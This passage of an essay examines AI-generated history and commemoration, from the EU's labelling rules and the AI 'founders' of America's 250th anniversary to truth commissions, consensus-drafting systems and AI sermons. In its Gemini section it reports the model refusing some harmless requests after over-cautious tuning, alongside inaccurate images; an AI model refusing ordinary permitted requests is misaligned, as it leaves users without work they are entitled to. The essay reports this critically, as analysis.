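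The European Commission interprets "public interest" broadly enough to include local matters. One of its examples of a text that needs a label is an AI summary, on a newspaper's website, of an article about a town council's decision. The guidelines don't discuss founding stories, but a booklet about how one village annexed another would probably count if it were presented as history. Fantasy novels don't need a label, so the river legend probably wouldn't either. Most advertising copy is also exempt, as are texts that circulate only within an organisation, so the coffee company could tell both customers and new staff about the garage without a label. It is hard to say how a regulator would treat the new scripture.

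The duty doesn't apply if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised real control over it. The reviewer must examine the substance, so a spell-check or quick approval isn't enough, and the European Commission treats fact-checking as a minimum requirement. The exception no longer applies if anyone uses AI to make substantive changes after the review. Organisations without established editorial standards, which may include a town council, can follow a code of practice, which the Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed as adequate, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026).

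Most of the commissioners in the invented requests could use this exception. An education ministry has editors, and the veterans' associations will check every line of their joint account before signing it. A proper fact-check would catch the handshake if the model had made it up, so the exception helps guard against honest mistakes.

It does much less about deliberate ones. Councillors who have read the records and want to say that both villages voted will not learn anything from a fact-check. A regulator might decide that they hadn't really reviewed the text and fine them for leaving off the label. But Article 50 would then require them to disclose that AI wrote the booklet, and they could do so without correcting the claim about the vote.

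The exception may still help the miller's granddaughter in a more modest way, by letting her know whom to write to. The European Commission wants whoever holds editorial responsibility to publish their identity and contact details, which in a printed booklet could go in the edition notice.

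## National founding stories and patriotic histories

Errors in a national history are harder for readers to correct than errors in a local anniversary booklet, where they know whom to write to. Governments can commission histories that children have to study, and a ten-year-old who reads a false account of national independence is unlikely to write to the ministry and may lose marks for doubting it. People also still use national stories to support claims about who has authority over Hawaii, which peoples count as founders of Canada, or what a state owes the descendants of people it enslaved.

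Patrons commissioned slanted national histories long before AI. In 1919 Mildred Lewis Rutherford of the United Daughters of the Confederacy published a checklist for judging schoolbooks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes her advice to reject any book that called Southern slaveholders cruel or unjust to the people they enslaved. Rutherford needed volunteers to check books one at a time, but an official could now paste the same checklist into a model's instructions and have it draft a new textbook that fits.

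### The American anniversary of 2026

For the 250th anniversary of the Declaration of Independence, the White House and PragerU produced more than 40 short videos in which AI-generated founders tell their own stories. The videos accompany 82 paintings in the Founders Museum, an exhibition next to the White House. PragerU is a conservative media organisation, not a university. Ten states have approved its material for their schools, according to WBUR's *Inside PragerU’s conservative push into American classrooms* (2026). PragerU's chief executive, Marissa Streit, said in NPR's *‘Founders Museum’ from White House and PragerU blurs history, AI-generated fiction* (2025) that White House experts and PragerU scholars made the videos from widely referenced historical sources.

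AI versions of the founders also appear in six "Freedom Trucks", mobile museums that travel the country and stop at schools and fairgrounds. Jacobs writes in *What to a young American is the 4th of July?*, a commentary on a Washington Post report, that Matthew Spalding of Hillsdale College, a private Christian college, wrote most of the trucks' content and PragerU supplied the visuals.

The public paid for much of the Freedom Trucks project. Reuters' *Trump's 'Freedom Trucks' celebrate US 250th anniversary with 'gift from God' message* (2026) reports a federal grant of $14 million for the trucks and another $10 million from Freedom 250, the organisation leading the Trump administration's anniversary events. The grant came from the Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS). 404 Media's *I Visited the 'Freedom Truck' to Meet PragerU's AI Slop Founders* describes a small notice near the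 floor of one truck, which said that neither PragerU nor Hillsdale had received federal funds and that both had contributed their own resources. Both accounts can be true if the government paid for the trucks and the two organisations donated the content.

The organisers wanted to unite people. At the first truck's launch in January, the agency's acting director praised an American story that "unites us under a single umbrella of shared history", in a speech published by IMLS (2026). He hoped the trucks would reach 20 million people. Bader (2026) reports in *Taxpayer-Funded 250th Anniversary Group Pushes AI Slop to Whitewash US History* that Education Secretary Linda McMahon had earlier said young people don't love America because they don't know it. If she is right, accurate teaching should be enough without made-up stories.

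### Words the founders never spoke

One of the AI founders, second president John Adams, says that facts do not care about our feelings. This is a catchphrase of Ben Shapiro, a commentator who presents videos for PragerU. Gizmodo noticed that the captions use Shapiro's wording, "your feelings".

The real Adams made much the same point while defending the British soldiers who had fired on a crowd in the Boston Massacre. He said that "Facts are stubborn things", and that our wishes and passions cannot alter them. ClickOnDetroit's *Stubborn things* adds that he was probably quoting a proverb. The scriptwriter could therefore have used an authentic line. Viewers who recognise Shapiro's line get a joke, but everyone else is left with the impression that a founder talked like a modern conservative. The video is a myth-as-lie for viewers who take the words as Adams's own.

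In the trucks, an AI-generated George Washington tells visitors that their rights are "a gift from God". Neither Reuters nor 404 Media traces the line to anything Washington wrote, so it is probably best treated as an embellishment unless someone finds a source. The idea was in circulation at the time. Thomas Jefferson called liberties a gift of God in *Notes on the State of Virginia*, in a passage condemning slavery.

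Critics object more to the prominence of religion than to the wording. Kate Carte, a historian of early America, told Reuters that loyalists and patriots both believed they were acting on their religious values, and that the conflict with Britain "really had nothing to do with religion". Bruce Westerman, a Republican congressman, had answered similar complaints by pointing out that the Declaration says people's Creator endowed them with rights. Carte and Westerman can both be right about the facts. They disagree about how much religion matters to an account of the founding, which historical records can't settle.

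Brendan Gillis of the American Historical Association told NPR that the videos mix preserved quotations with other commentary, and that viewers can't always tell which is which. Karin Wulf, a historian at Brown University, gave the example of Mercy Otis Warren, a writer of the Revolution who criticised the founders sharply. Warren compared America to a restless youth who had escaped a parent's authority too early. The AI version of Warren replaces her words and her disagreement with mild remarks about patriotism and liberty.

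Streit replied that viewers should understand the portrayals as "careful interpretations" grounded in letters, speeches and other writings of the period. That is a reasonable defence of historical drama if viewers know they are watching a drama. The videos end with a card that thanks PragerU and the Department of Education and states that the government does not endorse PragerU, but the card doesn't distinguish real quotations from invented lines. PragerU's *Freedom Trucks Mobile Museum* page does advertise "AI portraits", and few visitors will think they are watching real footage of Washington, but they could easily believe that he said what they hear. A transcript with the authentic words in quotation marks would deal with most of Gillis's objection.

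President Trump has also posted an AI video in which he shows Washington around a new White House ballroom. Rabey (2026), in *Founding Fathers change their minds, lose their fingers in AI videos*, observes that the founders' views in such videos seem to match those of the videos' creators. Viewers can at least tell that the ballroom scene is invented, because they know Washington never met Trump, but the Adams video gives them no such clue.

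### Portraits in matching blue coats

*Trump's Freedom 250 gives the founders an AI glow-up* (Asmelash and Brown) compares the AI-generated portraits on the Freedom 250 website with paintings from the founders' lifetimes. Every man in the AI portraits wears a nearly identical blue coat, and many have Washington's hair, although Benjamin Franklin wore plain grey in France to contrast republican simplicity with French pomp. Dolley Madison appears as an adult among the "Ladies of the Revolution", but she was eight in 1776.

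An invented face is an embellishment when no likeness survives. Franklin's blue coat goes further because it replaces something the record shows. Few people would care about one coat, but the historian Zara Anishanslin thinks the overall uniformity falsely suggests that the founders agreed in their politics and ideology.

Anishanslin doesn't object to all inaccurate art. She mentions Emanuel Leutze's 1851 painting of Washington crossing the Delaware, which has several errors but was meant to make a moment heroic. She also compares the gallery with *Bridgerton*, a television romance with inaccurate period costumes, but points out that the gallery is "purporting to be a history site". Its makers also can't easily defend it as only art, because the same series corrects another picture, which gives viewers reason to trust its own. In one video, according to the description of PragerU's *Declaration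 of Independence*, Jefferson and Franklin explain that a famous painting gets the Declaration wrong.

Mount Vernon, George Washington's estate, has used the same technology more openly. It worked with historians and with descendants of people enslaved there to create AI portraits of people whose likenesses are lost. Those faces are also guesses, but the estate tells the public so.

### What the trucks leave out

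The trucks also carry at least one falsehood. A display described Muhammad Ali as having "later disavowed" Islam, and CAIR, a Muslim civil rights organisation, asked for a correction because Ali was a devout Muslim. The writer may have misunderstood Ali's move from the Nation of Islam to Sunni Islam, but the display is a myth-as-lie even if nobody meant to deceive.

Most of the criticism concerns omissions. According to Jacobs, the trucks quote a promise in the Northwest Ordinance of 1787 that nobody would take the Indians' land without their consent, but don't tell visitors that the United States broke it. The quotation is authentic, but a child who reads only the promise will probably conclude that the government kept it, so the omission fails the exhibit's own criteria.

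The trucks' use of Frederick Douglass is harder to judge. The exhibit features "What to the Slave Is the Fourth of July?", a speech Douglass gave in 1852, after he had escaped from slavery. In it he calls the Constitution "a glorious liberty document" and tells his listeners to stand by the Declaration's principles, so the organisers are not inventing a patriotic Douglass. But they leave out his answer to the question in the title, where he calls the celebration a sham.

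Spalding defends the emphasis by asking whether a museum like this should teach that America is too problematic to celebrate, and says that the country's story was one of overcoming slavery. Josh Dunn, who directs a civics institute at the University of Tennessee, adds that a truck probably can't give an adequate picture of everything, and hopes visitors will read the whole speech. Lack of space is a good reason to leave out many things, but not the broken promise, which would take one sentence.

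Omissions like these can happen without AI and under different administrations. In 1932, mainstream celebrations of Washington's 200th birthday left out his involvement in slavery, despite the efforts of W. E. B. Du Bois and Carter G. Woodson, according to the abstract of a Time article (2026).

### Google's diverse founders

Two years before the anniversary, an AI model produced false images of the founders that leaned in the opposite political direction. In February 2024, users who asked Google's Gemini for pictures of America's founders received images of Black and Native American men in eighteenth-century dress. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 received images of people of several races in Nazi-style uniforms. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

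Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the model to show a range of people, which makes sense when someone asks for a picture of a person walking a dog. The tuning hadn't accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google began restoring images of people in August 2024 with a newer image model, Imagen 3, at first for some paying users. It still blocked photorealistic images of identifiable individuals.

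Gemini introduced the error in response to an innocent request, much as a model might invent the joint vote of 1921. The pictures were meant to be inclusive, but that doesn't make them accurate history. A child who believes that Black men signed the Declaration will find it harder to understand why Douglass called the celebration a sham. The Gemini images and the trucks' omissions both make the founding look more inclusive than it was, although their makers have very different politics.

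The musical *Hamilton* cast Black and Latino actors as founders without misleading audiences, because they know that actors don't have to look like the people they play. Gemini could similarly have offered a picture in the style of such a production, if it had described the picture that way.

Asmelash and Brown found that the men's portraits on the Freedom 250 site carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI products add to images. Without the prompts, it is hard to know whether someone asked for so many blue coats or the model produced them by default.

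### Governments and the national past

In March 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Restoring Truth and Sanity to American History". It directs the Interior Department to ensure that its monuments and markers do not "inappropriately disparage Americans past or living", and that they focus on the American people's achievements. The order doesn't regulate AI, but it could determine what a federal agency tells any writer, including an AI model, to write.

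In January 2026 the National Park Service responded to the order by removing a Philadelphia exhibit about the people enslaved in George Washington's presidential household, and the city sued (PBS News, *Philadelphia sues Trump administration over removal of slavery exhibit from public park*, 2026). By July the administration had put up replacement panels, which Farfan calls a whitewash in *Trump Whitewashes George Washington's Slavery History in New Display* (2026). An account of slavery in Washington's household can be true and still disparage him, so a writer who follows the order strictly may have to leave out facts that the subject requires.

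A second order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" of July 2025, does concern AI. It requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, called truth-seeking, requires models to answer requests for factual information truthfully, to "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. The second bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. One reason the order gives is that a model changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers in images, clearly a reference to Gemini. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put the principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026.

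The truth-seeking principle would count against a model that told a federal employee that Adams coined Shapiro's phrase. It less clearly covers an employee's request for a rousing speech in Adams's voice, since that isn't a request for factual information. The second principle explicitly allows slant that the user requests. The order therefore restricts what developers build into their models much more than what the government itself commissions.

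China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that damages the country's image or undermines national unity. They also require providers to take steps to make output more accurate and reliable. An earlier draft required generated content to be true and accurate.

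A separate law, in force since May 2018, bans distorting, defaming, desecrating or denying the deeds and spirit of heroes and martyrs. Since March 2021, serious cases of insulting or defaming them have been punishable by up to three years in prison. That year a court sentenced the blogger Qiu Ziming to eight months over posts that questioned the official account of Chinese deaths in a border clash with India. A provider whose model drafts a chapter on a national hero therefore has a strong reason to leave out doubts, even if the evidence supports them. Miller's defence of national myths relied on open debate, which is difficult when people can be jailed for expressing doubt.

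Chinese providers can't have their models refuse to discuss the past. Under a technical document from February 2024, which has since become the basis of a national standard, providers should test their models on questions the models should answer, including questions about Chinese history and about heroes and martyrs. A model may refuse no more than 5% of these questions. Since providers must also avoid giving offence, the official account is the safest answer, though only tests can show how much this changes what models write.

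### A patriotic passage that keeps to the facts

A speechwriter might worry that accuracy makes for dull speeches. Some conservatives already find the anniversary's rhetoric dull. Flannery (2026), in *America’s founders deserve better than AI slop*, compares today's speechwriters unfavourably with John Quincy Adams, the sixth president. But the record contains good material. For example, Marks describes how Richard Allen, a free Black minister, was the first to reveal publicly that Washington's will freed the people he owned. A model could write this for an anniversary speech:

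In December 1799, two weeks after George Washington died, Richard Allen asked Black Philadelphians to mourn him. Allen had been born into slavery, some of his listeners were still enslaved, and Washington had owned people since he was eleven. Allen told them that Washington's will freed the people he owned. All but one of them had to wait for their freedom, and more than half of the people enslaved at Mount Vernon were not his to free. Half a century later, Frederick Douglass told a crowd in Rochester that their Fourth of July was a sham to the slave, but he also told them to stand by the principles of the Declaration of Independence. This country owed both men more than it had given them, and both insisted that it keep its promises. Their insistence was also a kind of founding, and anyone here can continue it.

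The passage is openly patriotic, and a critic could fairly say that it picks one of Washington's better acts. It leaves out Ona Judge, who escaped from his household in Philadelphia in 1796 and whom he tried for years to recapture. That would be a serious omission in a speech about Washington and slavery, but it is easier to defend in this one, which is about how Allen and Douglass treated the country's promises. A listener who later reads about Judge may think less of Washington, but won't find that the speaker hid Washington's slaveholding or invented quotations.

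## Reconciliation narratives after conflict

The two veterans' associations that want a joint account of their civil war don't yet agree on who wronged whom, and some of the men who did the killing are still alive. By contrast, most people who hear a speech about Allen and Douglass already agree that slavery was wrong.

Suppose a war ended three years ago. A commander whose men shot villagers now leads a political party, and many of his former soldiers have kept their rifles. If the joint account of the war names him, they may start fighting again, and people may die who would have lived had it been vaguer. The families of the dead may know this and want peace more than they want a record. It would be arrogant for an outside writer, human or AI, to insist on the full truth when other people bear the risk.

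An account that hides the killings puts the burden of keeping the peace on the victims' families. They have to hear at public ceremonies that their relatives died in "the tragedy of the war", while the killers are spared embarrassment. Some families may accept this, but they can't consent for the others. A vague account also makes the killings easier to deny later.

Both arguments are strong, but the first supports saying less, at least for a while, and doesn't obviously support saying anything false. Countries have tried several approaches.

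### Truth commissions

South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, chaired by Archbishop Desmond Tutu, began hearings in 1996. People who had committed political crimes under apartheid could get amnesty if they disclosed everything they had done, without having to apologise. Its report stated as fact who had killed and tortured whom, as far as the commission could establish. It held the apartheid state responsible for most of the violations, but found that the liberation movements had committed some too. The African National Congress, by then in government, went to court to stop the report and lost.

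The commission left more room for personal experience by letting victims tell their stories in their own way, and its report distinguished this personal truth from forensic truth. The commission's mandate covered only killing, torture, abduction and severe ill-treatment, and the scholar Mahmood Mamdani objected that this excluded the ordinary workings of apartheid, such as forced removals and the pass laws. That limit is reasonable for a report on violent crimes, but it is a serious omission if people take the report as an account of apartheid.

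The political scientist James Gibson surveyed about 3,700 South Africans to find out whether the Truth and Reconciliation Commission had helped reconciliation. In *The Contributions of Truth to Reconciliation* (2006), he cautiously concludes that it had for some groups. People who accepted the commission's account tended to be more reconciled, and for white, Coloured and Asian South Africans, accepting it may have been a cause. He didn't find the same effect among Black South Africans, who had probably learned less from the commission because they already knew what apartheid was like. The survey can't fully rule out that people who were already reconciled were more willing to believe the commission. *Does Truth Lead to Reconciliation?* (2004) reports that contact between races also mattered.

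In *Overcoming Apartheid* (2004), James Gibson of Washington University in St. Louis argues that people who accept some blame find it easier to believe their enemies' complaints. He therefore thinks the most useful message from South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission was that both sides had done horrible things. A careless writer could turn this into a claim that both sides were equally to blame, which the commission didn't find. Gibson measured whether people accepted the commission's account, not whether it was accurate, so his results can't show that a false account would have worked less well.

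Under South Africa's amnesty, victims gave up the chance to see some perpetrators in court. *Truth, justice, and reconciliation* (2002) found that South Africans thought amnesty fairer when victims received compensation, a chance to speak and an apology. The government eventually paid victims much less than the Truth and Reconciliation Commission had recommended, and prosecutors pursued few of the people who had failed to get amnesty. In 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa set up an inquiry into whether someone had deliberately blocked those cases.

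### A randomised test in Sierra Leone

The political scientist David Mendeloff concluded in 2004 that many claims about the benefits of truth-telling "rest far more on faith than on sound logic or empirical evidence". The best evidence since then comes from Sierra Leone, where neighbours attacked one another during the civil war of 1991 to 2002.

*Can the wounds of war be healed?* (Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi, 2018) reports at length on an experiment whose main results the researchers had published in 2016. A local organisation, Fambul Tok ("Family Talk"), held forums for groups of about ten villages. After months of preparation, people gathered around a bonfire, where victims described what had happened to them and perpetrators confessed and asked for forgiveness. Nobody faced punishment for what they said. The researchers randomly assigned 50 of 100 such groups to the programme and compared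 them with the other 50.

The programme brought people closer together. People who had had a relative killed tended to be less forgiving, and the programme raised forgiveness by about 30% of that difference, according to an earlier draft, also called *Can the Wounds of War be Healed?* (2015). J-PAL's *Community Reconciliation in Sierra Leone* reports that trust in former fighters rose by 22% and that social networks were 11% stronger. People also joined more community groups, such as parent-teacher associations, and gave more to public facilities.

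The programme also made people's mental health worse. In villages that had it, 11% of people showed signs of clinical post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 8% elsewhere. Depression was 47% more common and anxiety 37% more common. In the villages the researchers followed longest, the benefits and the harms were still there 31 months after the ceremonies.

These results complicate both arguments. Hearing the truth didn't restart the violence or drive neighbours apart, and people forgave the fighters without significantly changing their views on how responsible the fighters had been. But a public reckoning that is supposed to serve victims can also hurt them. Cilliers and colleagues suggest combining such forums with continuing counselling, which may be hard to provide, as the country had one psychiatrist when the war ended.

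The experiment compared truth-telling with no programme, so it can't show what effect a softened account would have had. The programme also set up women's groups and, in some places, communal farms, although the researchers think the forums caused most of the effects. In *Reconciliation in Sierra Leone*, Casey and Glennerster (2016) note that the ceremonies cost only about $200 per location, but they warn against assuming that the ceremonies would work as well after an ethnic war, since Sierra Leone's war wasn't fought along ethnic lines.

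### Spain's agreed silence

After the dictator Francisco Franco died in 1975, Spain's main parties largely agreed not to use the civil war of the 1930s or the dictatorship against one another. An amnesty law of 1977 freed political prisoners and protected the regime's officials from prosecution. The parties had reason to be careful, because officers who had served Franco still ran the army, and some of them attempted a coup in 1981.

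The agreement made almost no claims about the past. It left open who had been responsible for what, and it didn't require anyone to believe a false history. Historians could publish, and did. In Abizadeh's imagined country, by contrast, citizens forge documents to hide a wartime betrayal.

Spain became a stable democracy, which is the best evidence for agreed silence, though one country can't show how much the silence contributed. Much of the harm fell on families whose relatives lay in unmarked mass graves. Volunteers began exhuming the dead with forensic methods in 2000. A 2007 law recognised the victims and offered support for exhumations, but families still had to initiate much of the work. A second law, in 2022, made the state responsible for finding the missing and declared the convictions of Franco's political courts void. By then, most of the victims' widows and many of their children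 had died.

Spain is still arguing about its past. In 2024 Aragon repealed its regional memory law, and Valencia replaced its own with a "concord" law that critics say blurs the difference between the dictatorship and other political violence. Spain's silence postponed the dispute, which may have been very valuable in 1977, but didn't prevent it.

### Two histories on one page

The Peace Research Institute in the Middle East (PRIME) took the opposite approach and produced a textbook that gives conflicting Israeli and Palestinian accounts of the same events, including the 1948 war. Dan Bar-On, an Israeli professor of behavioural science, and Sami Adwan, a Palestinian lecturer in education, founded the institute in 1998. USIP's *The Dual Narrative Teaching Process* describes pages in three equal sections, with the two accounts at the sides and space between them for pupils to write in. Six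 Israeli and six Palestinian teachers worked on the project, along with six international observers, according to EuroClio's *Learning Each Other's Historical Narrative* (2019).

The Georg Eckert Institute's *PRIME Dual-Narrative History Project* explains that the project's founders didn't think a joint history was possible yet because there wasn't enough common ground. The book as a whole therefore claims only that each community tells the story this way. It leaves open which account is right, and pupils have to work that out or live with not knowing.

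This presents the disagreement honestly, but it can make different kinds of disagreement look the same. Adwan said in Agos' *Enemy is the one whose story we don't know* that "there is no one history". That is reasonable if it means that 1948 can be a war of independence to one people and a catastrophe to another, but less convincing about numbers. PRIME itself found that the two sides' existing schoolbooks gave different figures for how many Palestinians became refugees in 1948. The sources may leave a range of possible figures, but two incompatible figures can't both be right. A third column could give the evidence for each figure.

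The Forward's *Banned Textbook Offers a Lesson in Mideast Politics* reports that both education ministries later banned the book. We learn more from the bans about the ministries than about how the book affects pupils, but a method that needs schools can't do much without access to them.

### Wording that each side can read its own way

Negotiators often choose wording because it has more than one meaning. Northern Ireland's Good Friday Agreement of 1998 acknowledges "a deep and profoundly regrettable legacy of suffering" without saying who caused it. On weapons, the parties promised to "use any influence they may have" to get paramilitary groups to disarm within two years. Many unionists took this to mean that the IRA had to disarm if its political allies, Sinn Féin, were to stay in government. Sinn Féin took it as a promise to try to get the IRA to disarm.

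The ambiguity helped the parties sign, and the agreement ended most of the violence. But the dispute about weapons came back almost at once, and in February 2000 the British government suspended the new institutions over it. The IRA completed its disarmament in 2005. The agreement also didn't address who was responsible for past killings, and that question has stayed open longer. In 2023 Parliament passed a law offering conditional immunity to people who gave information about the killings, and a Belfast court ruled the next year that the immunity breached human rights.

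Ambiguity is easier to defend in a promise than in a history, because the parties can keep bargaining about what a promise requires but can't change what happened. Suppose two associations agree on a joint account which says that "mistakes led to deaths at the village". One can tell its members that this admits a massacre, while the other tells its members that it describes crossfire. The negotiators aren't deceiving each other, but at least one group of members will come away with a false belief.

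### How the Habermas Machine drafted common ground

A model asked to write a joint account has to find words that people on both sides will accept. Google DeepMind built a system for a similar task and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people could reach agreement by reasoning together under fair conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It ran on Chinchilla, a language model that was already dated, but later projects have built on the procedure:

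1. About five people each write a short private opinion on the question.
2. One language model drafts many candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. The voting rule prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
5. The participants rank the leading candidates themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
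6. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements and repeats the election. The participants then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

In one trial, 75 groups compared the machine's first statements with statements written by a group member who had received some training and could earn a bonus for writing well. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human writers were not professional mediators, so the result doesn't show that the machine could replace one.

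In three further sets of groups, participants chose the statements revised after criticism over the first versions 64% to 68% of the time. The first statements gave minority opinions about as much weight as their share of the group, 29%, and the revised ones gave them 36%. Groups also became less divided. In one set, the share of groups that unanimously supported one side of the question rose from 23% to 39%. Merely reading one another's opinions did not have this effect. Human mediators' statements also seemed to bring people together when participants preferred them to the machine's, so the mediation may matter more than whether a person or a machine does it.

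Opinions on Brexit didn't change, even though the researchers had screened out questions likely to provoke offensive comments. After a conflict, questions such as who killed someone's brother would be much harder.

The machine also didn't check facts. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) say in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the original design deliberately set aside the quality of information to concentrate on combining opinions fairly. They suggest adding a source of reliable information, and speculate that such systems could help parties negotiate the text of a document.

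### From the laboratory to a war

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues, then a joint one. Participants wrote statements and voted on one another's. GPT-4 models turned the most widely accepted statements into polished drafts, which people from each side reviewed before a final vote.

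To stop a large group from outvoting a small one, the organisers scored each statement *s* by its support in the group that liked it least:

$$a_{\min}(s) = \min_{G} a(s, G)$$

Here *a(s, G)* is the share of group *G* that agrees with statement *s*. If 95% of one group, 90% of another and 40% of the third agree, the score is 40%.

All ten published statements scored at least 84%. The participants' first demand to world leaders, an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages, scored 92%. A call to end the occupation and settlement expansion scored lowest. The participants already worked for peace, so the scores are weak evidence of what other Israelis and Palestinians would accept, and there was no comparison group.

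Konya and colleagues warn that the method may favour bland statements, because people agree more easily on abstractions. The most useful result for a writer may be a distinction that came from a discussion between people. Israeli participants had said they wouldn't accept anyone justifying the attack of 7 October 2023, and others worried that this would prevent any discussion of its causes. They agreed that justifying the attack means calling it morally right, while explaining it means saying what led to it.

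*Habermolt* (2026) automates more of the process by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because taking part demands so much of their attention. That could suit a planning dispute, but it seems a poor fit for reconciliation, where a widow may want to hear the other side's veterans acknowledge her husband's death themselves. There is also a more basic objection to aiming for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the scholar Volpe's argument that Habermas himself didn't want deliberation organised around reaching consensus.

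### Agreeing on an opinion and agreeing on a fact

"We want one day of remembrance" expresses a shared opinion, so it is true if the members of both associations sincerely accept it. "The soldiers fired first" is a factual claim and can be false even if every member votes for it.

A system that looks for the widest support scores each sentence by how many participants accept it. Suppose the records show that soldiers from one side shot villagers, but most of that side's veterans deny it. "Soldiers shot villagers" will get a low score, and "Both communities suffered terribly" will get a high one. The villagers who were killed can't take part, and their families may not have been invited. The system could then produce a joint account that omits the massacre, even though no participant asked it to hide anything.

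Tessler, Evans and colleagues define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. That is a sensible basis for planning a ceremony, but someone who reads a joint account of the conflict thirty years later will take it as a claim about what happened.

It would be better to separate the two tasks. The associations and the model could first list the factual claims and, based on the evidence, mark each one as established, disputed or currently impossible to settle. Members could correct the list by producing evidence. They would vote only on the tone, the emphasis and what the two associations hope for.

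### A paragraph on a massacre

Suppose the records show the following about Dren, an invented village. Southern soldiers entered it on 9 April in the third year of the war. Investigators later identified the bodies of 61 Northern civilians whom the soldiers had shot, and nine villagers are still missing. On 3 April, Northern fighters had killed 14 Southern civilians on a bus at Halm. Southern veterans say someone in Dren fired first. Survivors deny it, and the physical evidence doesn't settle the matter. Two soldiers testified that their commander ordered the killings, but he denied it until he died.

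A model that aimed only for agreement might write: "That spring, tragedy came to Dren and Halm, and both communities lost people they loved." This is true, but a reader wouldn't learn that anyone had killed anyone. Here is a version that both associations could sign:

> On 9 April, in the third year of the war, Southern soldiers entered the village of Dren and shot Northern civilians. Investigators have identified 61 of the dead. Nine other villagers are still missing. Six days earlier, Northern fighters had killed 14 Southern civilians on a bus at Halm. Some of us believe the killings at Halm help explain what happened at Dren, but none of us believes they justify it. We still disagree about whether anyone in Dren fired at the soldiers first. Two soldiers testified that their commander ordered the killings, and he denied it until his death. We ask anyone who knows where the missing are to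 tell their families. Each year we will read the names of the dead of Dren and Halm together.

The first four sentences state what the evidence establishes. The next three report what the signatories believe, so they are true only if the members hold those views, and the associations would have to ask their members. The sentence about the commander reports the testimony but leaves open who was telling the truth. The last two sentences are a request and a promise.

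Southern veterans may not want to sign the first sentence, and Northern families may feel that mentioning Halm makes excuses for Dren. The model could move the mention of Halm to a separate paragraph, but if it removed the soldiers from the first sentence, readers would no longer know who did the killing. If the Southern association still refused to sign, the honest options would be to publish two accounts or to wait. If the evidence had settled who fired first, it would be wrong to keep the line about that question, because anyone still disputing the answer would be rejecting the evidence.

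Without the records, the model should leave the date and the number of dead blank, because a single invented figure could give deniers a reason to reject the whole account. Hearing such things in public can harm survivors, as it did in Sierra Leone, so the associations should show the families the text well before anyone reads it aloud.

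## Religious texts and brand stories

People who hear the joint account of Dren will take it as a claim about what happened, because two veterans' associations have signed it. It is harder to know how people will take a scripture or the story on a bag of coffee. Worshippers can disagree about which of their stories are history, and some shoppers think the kindly farmer on a label is a real person. Religious texts and brand stories have little else in common, but in both, whether a sentence deceives nobody or thousands of people can depend on how it is framed.

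### Sermons and prayers

A model can write most prayers without making any claim about the past. A sermon is different, because preachers speak in their own voice. Suppose a pastor asks a model for a sermon on grief, and the draft includes the line "Last winter I sat with a man on the night his wife died." If the pastor reads it out, the congregation will believe in a visit that never happened, even if the sermon's doctrine is orthodox. The model could instead leave a gap for one of the pastor's own memories.

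Many clergy are wary of AI sermons. Religion News Service's *AI sermons & ethics* (2025) cites a survey in which 12% of senior Protestant clergy said they were comfortable using AI to write sermons, while 43% saw its merits for preparation and research. Some churches make a similar distinction. According to *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has told members in its handbook since December 2025 that AI can help with research, editing and translation, but can't replace the individual work and spiritual guidance that talks, prayers and blessings require. A month earlier, Deseret News (2025) reported that the church was also setting limits on AI images of deity.

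Other religious leaders object to AI sermons because of what they think preaching is. Leo XIV (2026), in *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*, asked priests to resist the temptation to prepare homilies with AI. He said a brain weakens without exercise, as muscles do, but his main reason was that a true homily shares the preacher's faith, which AI can never do. James Burnett, head of the Belfast School of Theology, says in Evangelicals Now's *Should AI be used in sermons?* (2026) that an AI sermon may sound eloquent but "will lack power". These objections rest on theology rather than on anyone being misled, so they would still apply if the pastor announced that a model had written every word.

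Southern Baptist leaders put more weight on honesty. Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026) tells ministers to discuss their use of AI openly with their churches and not to pass off the work of "someone or something" as their own. It adds that if ministers can't be open about a use of AI, it might lead others to doubt their integrity. People who aren't religious could also test a use of AI by asking whether they could be open about it.

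PC(USA)'s *How to craft a ‘wonderfully human sermon’ in the age of AI* (2026) quotes Alison Gerber, who studies preaching at Baylor University. She told preachers in a webinar that all of them would probably feel pressure to let AI write a sermon at some point, and that there was "no shame" if they already had. Pastors who expect to be shamed for using AI have a reason to hide it, so her tone may do as much for honesty as a rule would.

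Rabbi Joshua Franklin told his congregation in New York that he was about to deliver a plagiarised sermon, then asked them to guess who had written it. When they couldn't, he revealed that it was ChatGPT (Fortune, 2023). His warning let him keep ChatGPT's role a surprise without giving anyone reason to think the words were his.

### Retelling a scripture

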